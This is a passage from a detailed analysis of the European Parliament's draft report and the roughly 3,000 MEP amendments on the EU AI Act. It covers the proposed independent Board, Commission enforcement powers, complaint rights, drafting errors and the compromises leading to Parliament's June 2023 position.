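Civil society groups liked these additions but wanted more. AlgorithmWatch objected that private companies did not have to register their uses and that public bodies had to register only high-risk ones. The coalition pointed to the labour market, where private employers make most decisions. This gap would have hurt journalists and researchers more than job applicants, who would learn of the system from the employer. The 2024 Act did not extend registration to private users.

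The groups' more important demand was for a fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a user examines, before deploying a system, how it could affect people's rights. EDRi wanted both public and private users to complete and publish one. The coalition argued that only the user knows the context in which a system will operate, and noted that members of the Dutch parliament had already backed mandatory assessments. This was a strong argument, because a scoring program that is harmless in one office can do serious harm in another. The 2024 Act requires an assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems, but not from most private employers.

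### An independent Board and a lead authority

The Commission had proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' handling of personal data. The Commission would have chaired the Board, and the Board would have needed its consent to adopt rules of procedure. Amendments 179 to 211 would make the Board independent. Each member state would have one vote, and the members would elect one of themselves as chair for three years. The Supervisor and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights would attend without a vote. The Board could examine questions on its own initiative and would consult industry, civil society and academics twice a year.

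The Board's independence under the draft report was limited because the Commission would still provide its administrative and analytical support. The 2024 Act gave the chair to a member state but left the Board mainly advisory, with a secretariat provided by the Commission.

The draft report would also have required each country to name a single national supervisory authority, free from outside instructions, within three months of the law's entry into force. In cross-border cases, the authority of the country where the provider or user was based would lead, and the authorities would try to reach a consensus. If they seriously disagreed, the Board would issue a recommendation within three months.

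This system might have handled ordinary disputes poorly. If an Irish company sold a tool to a French employer, both the Irish and the French authority would have fitted the description of the lead authority. The rapporteurs called the Board a place for "arbitration", but its recommendations would not have bound the parties as an arbitrator's decision normally does. The 2024 Act has no general lead-authority system, and it lets countries appoint several authorities provided one serves as the single contact point.

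### When the Commission could take over

The rapporteurs wanted to avoid enforcement problems seen "in other governance setups". They probably had the GDPR in mind, since critics had long complained that the Irish authority, which leads on many large technology companies, was too slow. Their answer, modelled partly on the Digital Services Act, was to let the Commission handle some cases itself. Under Article 68a, it could open proceedings in three situations:

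- A system appeared to cause a "widespread infringement". This meant harm to people's collective interests in at least two member states other than the one where the breach originated or the provider was based. The same unlawful practice by one company in at least three member states at once also counted.
- A system posed a risk that affected, or was likely to affect, at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population.
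- A system had apparently broken the rules in two or more member states, and the national authorities concerned had taken no action.

Suppose an Irish company sells a recruitment tool that, because of poor training data, rejects qualified applicants of North African origin in France and Spain. This would be a widespread infringement, because the harm occurs in two countries other than Ireland. The Commission could open a case at once, even if the Irish authority was already investigating. It would not need to show that the authorities had failed to act, or that 45 million people were at risk, which would be hard to show unless a huge job site used the tool.

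If the tool harms applicants only in France, the infringement is no longer widespread, because only one country outside Ireland is affected. The tool could not plausibly put 45 million people at risk, since the whole French labour force is only around 30 million. The remaining ground is inaction by the authorities, but the Commission probably could not step in even if both did nothing. Recital 80a describes an infringement that "affects natural persons in at least two Member States", and this one affects people in only one. A lawyer might argue that the data rules were broken in two countries, first by the company in Ireland and again through the tool's use in France, but the recital refers to where people are affected.

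It's reasonable to leave a national problem to national authorities, and the French authority could still have ordered the tool off the French market. The draft report was weaker on the cases that the Commission did take. Once the Commission opened proceedings, national authorities would have had to stop their own investigations of the company, except for work the Commission requested. The rapporteurs set no deadline for the Commission to finish, so a slow Commission case could have prevented the French authority from acting sooner.

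Under Articles 68b to 68i, the Commission could demand information within 15 days, inspect premises unannounced, test datasets, reverse engineer a system and request its source code. It could interview people only with their consent. Before finding a breach, it had to send the company its preliminary findings. It could then order corrections and, if the company failed to make them, restrict or ban the system. It could impose temporary measures earlier if people faced an urgent risk of serious harm.

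The Commission could also impose the fines already in its proposal. For breaches of the data rules, these went up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. With a turnover of €1 billion, the Irish company would have risked a fine of up to €60 million. Amendment 280 added fines of up to 2% of turnover for withholding information or refusing an inspection. But amendment 279 mentioned only providers and users of high-risk systems, so, read literally, it did not let the Commission fine a company for selling a banned system that was not also on the high-risk list.

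The 2024 Act left out this general power. It gave the Commission exclusive charge of general-purpose models and left most other AI to national authorities, except for systems that a provider builds on its own model. The European Union's 2026 regulation widened the exception to cover systems built on a model from the same corporate group, and AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Digital Services Act defines these platforms and search engines by a threshold of 45 million monthly users, the same number the rapporteurs had used for a different test. But if the Irish company built its tool on another firm's model and sold it directly to employers, national authorities would still handle the case, however many countries it affected.

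### Complaints, courts and explanations

Article 68j gave people affected by any AI system within the law's scope, high-risk or not, the right to complain to a national authority where they lived or worked, or where the alleged breach took place. A rejected applicant in Lyon could therefore complain in France about the Irish tool. The authority had to give a preliminary response within three months and a decision within six. Under Article 68k, the applicant could challenge a binding decision in the French courts, or sue the authority if it ignored the complaint or missed its deadlines.

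This was one of the draft's most valuable additions, because it did not leave enforcement to the authorities' own priorities. But the rapporteurs did not reconcile it with the rest of their system. If the Commission took over the case, the French authority would have had to stop investigating but still give the applicant a decision within six months.

An applicant also needs to know what to complain about. Both EDRi and the coalition asked for a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The coalition argued that the GDPR did not clearly provide one, and that its rules on automated decisions might cover only those made with no human involvement. On that reading, most applicants would get no help, because high-risk systems usually assist a human. The argument is convincing, since an applicant learns far more from "the software marked you down for a two-year gap in employment" than from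 "software ranked your application". The coalition also wanted public interest organisations to be able to trigger investigations, which would help where many people each suffer a small loss.

The 2024 Act partly met both demands. It gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems. It also lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to an authority. But it omits the three- and six-month deadlines and leaves court action against an inactive authority to existing law.

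### Where the draft did not fit together

Some of the draft's provisions depended on others that did not exist. Amendment 309 required public bodies to register a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment "in accordance with the obligation" set out in the law. No amendment created that obligation, so a public body such as a city council would have had to summarise an assessment that no rule required it to make. The reference may be left over from an article that the rapporteurs discussed but could not agree on.

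The lack of a right to compensation was a more serious gap. In recital 84b, the rapporteurs wrote that people should be able to get compensation for direct damage caused by a breach of the law. But a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a right, and none of the articles mentioned compensation. The rejected applicant could have won the complaint and still received no compensation under the Act. The 2024 Act contains no right to compensation either. The recital also included companies and organisations in the right to complain, but Article 68j gave that right only to natural persons.

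The rapporteurs also described the Commission's new powers inconsistently. According to their explanatory statement, the Commission could step in over inaction if an infringement affected at least three member states, but Article 68a(1)(c) set the threshold at two. The article would have prevailed because the statement has no legal force, though MEPs who read only the statement would have thought the power narrower than it was.

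Other mistakes were clerical. Amendments 137 and 138 imposed the same duty on users in almost the same words, and Article 68a referred to an Article 67e that did not exist. Several references in the new enforcement chapter gave an article number that was one too high, which suggests that the rapporteurs removed or merged an article late in the drafting. Parliament's lawyers could easily have corrected these errors, but the missing impact assessment and the missing right to compensation required political decisions.

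## The amendments tabled by MEPs and what became of them

Benifei and Tudorache had left the hardest questions out of their draft report, so MEPs had to raise them through amendments. The committees debated the draft on 11 May 2022, and MEPs had until 1 June to table amendments. According to Table.Media, that deadline had been extended. The amendments fill nine documents, dated 13 June on Parltrack.

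IMCO and LIBE debated the amendments on 30 June. According to the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 30 juni 2022* (2022), the meeting opened at 14.03 and closed at 15.02, almost an hour earlier than planned. That left little more than a second per amendment, so MEPs could only state their priorities. Agence Europe reported that Benifei told them the amendments "show how important this regulation is".

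### Some 3,000 or more than 3,300

Agence Europe reported "some 3,000" amendments. Table.Media first reported more than 3,300, then over 3,000 in its *AI Act* (2022). The figures differ because the draft report used numbers 1 to 309, so the other amendments start at 310. The highest number in Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* is 3311, an amendment to the title of the bill's last annex. Amendments are numbered in the order of the bill, so few if any can have come after it.

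3311 − 309 = 3,002

MEPs therefore tabled at least 3,002 amendments, and the higher figure includes the rapporteurs' 309.

Adding up each MEP's amendments overstates the total. Parltrack lists 491 amendments for Voss, and its *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 361. The lists for just eleven MEPs add up to 4,002, a thousand more than all the amendments together. This is partly because MEPs sign amendments jointly. Amendment 311, for example, counts towards Tudorache's total but also appears in Parltrack's *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* and *193 Amendments of Sandro GOZI related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

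Some lists also include amendments from other committees. Parltrack's *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)* starts with amendment 310, which Repasi (S&D) and three colleagues tabled in JURI. The European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), a JURI document of 24 March, contains amendments 310 to 527. The lead committees reused these numbers for different amendments in June.

### Why there were so many

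Where the draft report proposed nothing, each group had to write its own text, as happened with the first line of the high-risk list, on biometrics. The table lists one signatory for each amendment, though others may have signed too.

| Text | MEP and group | What would count as high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | – | Remote identification, live or from recordings |
| 3047 | Tudorache (Renew) | The same, plus remote categorisation in public places and emotion recognition |
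| 3048 | Voss (EPP) | Remote identification or categorisation, but only without consent and with legal effects or discrimination |
| 3052, with 3064, 3068 and 3076 | Kateřina Konečná (The Left) | Systems that "are or may be used" for identification, and verification in public places, workplaces and education |

Suppose a supermarket compares customers' faces with photographs of known shoplifters. The Commission's text and Tudorache's would have classed the system as high-risk. Under Voss's text, the supermarket could have put up a sign at the entrance and argued that customers gave "implied consent" by walking in. Konečná's text would have covered the supermarket's system, but also a fingerprint lock on an office door, which does not need the same duties as a system that searches a crowd.

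Other amendments were duplicates. Voss's amendment 310 and Tudorache's 311 add the same reference to an opinion of the European Central Bank. Parltrack's *Activities of Eva MAYDELL related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes amendment 2880, which would protect companies in a regulatory sandbox from fines if they followed the authority's recommendations. Tudorache's 2881 does the same. Voss signed two identical amendments on medical devices, 3032 with Maydell and 3033 without her.

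Identical amendments did not always have the same purpose. Voss (3186) and Konečná (3185) both proposed deleting the high-risk entry on crime analytics, meaning software that searches large datasets about people for hidden patterns. Voss's deletion would have freed the police from the high-risk duties for this software. Konečná also proposed deleting the entries on police lie detectors, profiling and crime prediction, probably because The Left wanted to ban these uses instead.

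MEPs also tabled fallback amendments. Konečná's amendment 3198 would delete the entry on assessing the risk posed by people who enter the EU, while her amendment 3202 would keep it and extend it to contractors working for the authorities. Only one of the two could pass, but both counted towards the total number of amendments.

### Where the groups disagreed

An amendment commits only the MEPs who sign it, and groups sometimes contradicted themselves. The main divisions are still visible.

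Tudorache now wanted to ban police from using live biometric identification in public places, without exceptions. Amendment 450 put the ban in the preamble, and 464 and several others deleted the passages explaining the exceptions. Voss left those passages as they were and rejected the ban on predictive policing that the rapporteurs had thought uncontroversial. Amendments 3153 and 3179 kept predictive policing systems on the high-risk list, with an exception for software used to comply with laws on terrorism and money laundering. Parltrack also lists two amendments by Konečná extending the list to migration forecasting (3219) and border surveillance (3227).

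MEPs disagreed even about the law's purpose. Birgit Sippel (S&D) proposed replacing the stated aim of improving the internal market with protecting fundamental rights, health, safety and the environment (amendment 314 in Parltrack's *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)*). This reopened the question behind the dispute between IMCO and LIBE. Voss's amendment 346 kept the internal market aim and added that clear rules should support the use of AI.

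The definition of AI divided them along similar lines. Voss wanted to exclude "logistic regression and other techniques that are similarly transparent, explainable and interpretable" (357). Amendments 3015 and 3020 also removed logic-based and statistical methods from the Commission's list, leaving only machine learning. A bank's old statistical credit model would then have fallen outside the law. Voss's argument has some force because a person can challenge a simple formula more easily than a neural network, but only if the bank discloses the formula, which the amendments did not require.

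Juan Fernando López Aguilar (S&D), who chaired LIBE, preferred to define AI by its ability to "perceive, reason and act", according to Parltrack's *279 Amendments of Juan Fernando LÓPEZ AGUILAR related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Renew was split. Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)* records that in ITRE she proposed a "machine-based system" that pursues human-defined objectives. But her Renew colleague Tudorache and Benifei had struck out "human-defined" in their draft.

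The EPP's most important proposal on the high-risk list was amendment 3046, which Voss and Maydell both signed. It would have made a listed system high-risk only if its intended purpose and specific use posed a significant risk of harm or of an adverse impact on fundamental rights. This filter was sensible, since a program that sorts job applications by date needs less control than one that ranks the applicants. But the intended purpose depended on the system's "instructions to use", which the provider writes, so a provider could have escaped the duties by wording them carefully.

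Voss also proposed deleting credit scoring from the list (3126). Voss and Maydell proposed moving medical devices to a part of the bill where their own sectoral laws would continue to apply and the AI requirements would have only an indirect effect. Konečná, by contrast, proposed adding systems that decide on access to housing, electricity, heating and the internet (3122).

The treatment of general-purpose AI depended largely on whether providers would be responsible only for the purpose they had chosen. Voss's filter considered only the intended purpose, so a model sold for no particular purpose would have stayed outside the high-risk rules. Konečná's wording, "are or may be used", would have covered a general image model that could identify faces, even if its provider sold it for sorting holiday photographs. This was too broad, because almost any capable model may be used for something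 on the high-risk list. The "reasonably foreseeable use" that Konečná proposed for technical documentation (3245) was a better test. It would have stopped providers from ignoring obvious uses without making them responsible for every possible one.

Few MEPs went as far on governance as Alviina Alametsä (Greens/EFA). The rapporteurs wanted an independent Board that gave recommendations, but Alametsä's amendment 2478 would have made the Board the enforcement authority for large companies, as Parltrack shows. The amendment defined these companies by turnover thresholds that closely follow EU merger law, including the outdated term "Community-wide". Merger law requires a company to meet all of the thresholds. The amendment required only "one of the following" but joined the last two with "and". Read as alternatives, the thresholds would have covered many medium-sized companies.

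Alametsä's other proposals were more practical. Amendment 2564 would make each country's data protection authority its AI supervisor, and Amendment 2784 would let non-profit organisations bring complaints without a mandate from a victim. Amendment 2782 would give people a right to compensation for material or non-material harm, which the joint draft's articles did not include. Alametsä also proposed replacing "user" with "deployer", the term used in the final Act.

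EPP MEPs Voss and Maydell (amendment 3009) and Renew MEP Tudorache (amendment 3008) wanted the Commission to request technical standards within six months, with any delay added to the transitional period. The standards did come late, which was one reason the EU deferred the high-risk rules in 2026.

### Where Tudorache departed from the joint draft

Rapporteurs can table amendments like any other MEP, and Tudorache used this right to change several parts of the text agreed with Benifei.

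The joint draft had listed programs that write complex text as high-risk. Amendment 3237 would have exempted those "used exclusively" for content that a person reviews and for which someone in the EU is liable or holds editorial responsibility. This would have helped a newspaper whose editors check every machine-written article. But a company selling the same program to newspapers and to anonymous websites could not have claimed that it was used only this way, so the exemption would mainly have helped makers of specialised newsroom software. The amendment would also have exempted deepfakes in evidently artistic or fictional films.

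Amendment 3154 would have kept the high-risk entry on individual risk assessments by police, which the joint draft deleted. This would have closed the gap the draft left for software that predicts who might become a victim of crime. But the entry also covered predictions about offenders, which Tudorache wanted to ban in amendment 443. The committees would have had to remove those predictions from the entry to make the two amendments consistent.

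The draft had kept the exemption for AI in the EU's large migration and security databases. Under amendment 2946, the operators would have had four years after the law entered into force to comply. In several amendments, including 2983 and 2989, Tudorache also proposed replacing the Board with an "AI Office".

### What the other committees asked for

ITRE adopted its opinion on 14 June 2022, a day after the date on the lead committees' amendments. According to the European Parliament (2022), Maydell called for an internationally recognised definition of AI, realistic standards and an EU-wide programme of regulatory sandboxes, detailed in a new annex. Small companies would have better access to the sandboxes and a role in standard-setting, codes of conduct and the Board. Maydell also pursued the programme in the lead committees with Amendment 3311, which Voss signed too. It distinguished "physical"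 sandboxes for AI built into products from "cyber" sandboxes for standalone AI.

CULT's opinion, also from June, dealt with education and culture and with the classification of high-risk systems. Sergey Lagodinsky (Greens/EFA) spoke for CULT at the debate on 30 June.

JURI was the last committee to finish. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), dated 12 September, is 74 pages long and covers the articles on which JURI had the final say in committee. In amendment 310, tabled in JURI, Repasi and the other S&D members had asked for a law "based on ethical principles", in keeping with the committee's claim to lead on AI ethics.

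MEPs in TRAN proposed exemptions for AI used exclusively for military purposes or developed solely for scientific research, according to Parltrack. The final Act contains exemptions for both.

### From 3,000 amendments to one text

Committees rarely vote on thousands of amendments one by one. The rapporteurs collect the competing versions of an article, draft a compromise amendment and negotiate it with the shadow rapporteurs. The committee votes on the compromise first. If it passes, the amendments it replaces fall without a vote.

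IMCO and LIBE discussed such compromises on 26 October 2022. The European Parliament's *Minutes, Meeting of Wednesday 26 October 2022* (2022) show that the meeting lasted 46 minutes and that a Commission official and eight MEPs from five groups spoke. The rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs did the main bargaining outside these meetings. It lasted "long months", according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*.

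The simplest amendments needed no bargaining. For example, the identical amendments 310 and 311 became Amendment 1 in the committees' report of May 2023, published by the European Parliament. The definition of AI required a compromise. The text that the European Parliament (2024) published after the plenary vote defines AI as a "machine-based system", as Beer had proposed, but says its objectives can be "explicit or implicit", so the rapporteurs succeeded in removing "human-defined". It also omits the Commission's list of techniques.

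The groups also traded concessions across articles. The EPP obtained a filter based on significant risk, and the text described the high-risk list as "critical areas and use cases", close to the "critical use cases" in Voss and Maydell's amendment 3044. The left-wing groups and Renew obtained a ban without exceptions on live biometric identification in public places. Tudorache's AI Office replaced the Board. The negotiators also added duties for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other AI systems. Foundation models had become much more prominent since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

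The two committees adopted the report by a large majority on 11 May 2023. On 14 June the plenary rejected the EPP's attempt to restore exceptions to the biometric ban and adopted Parliament's position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.
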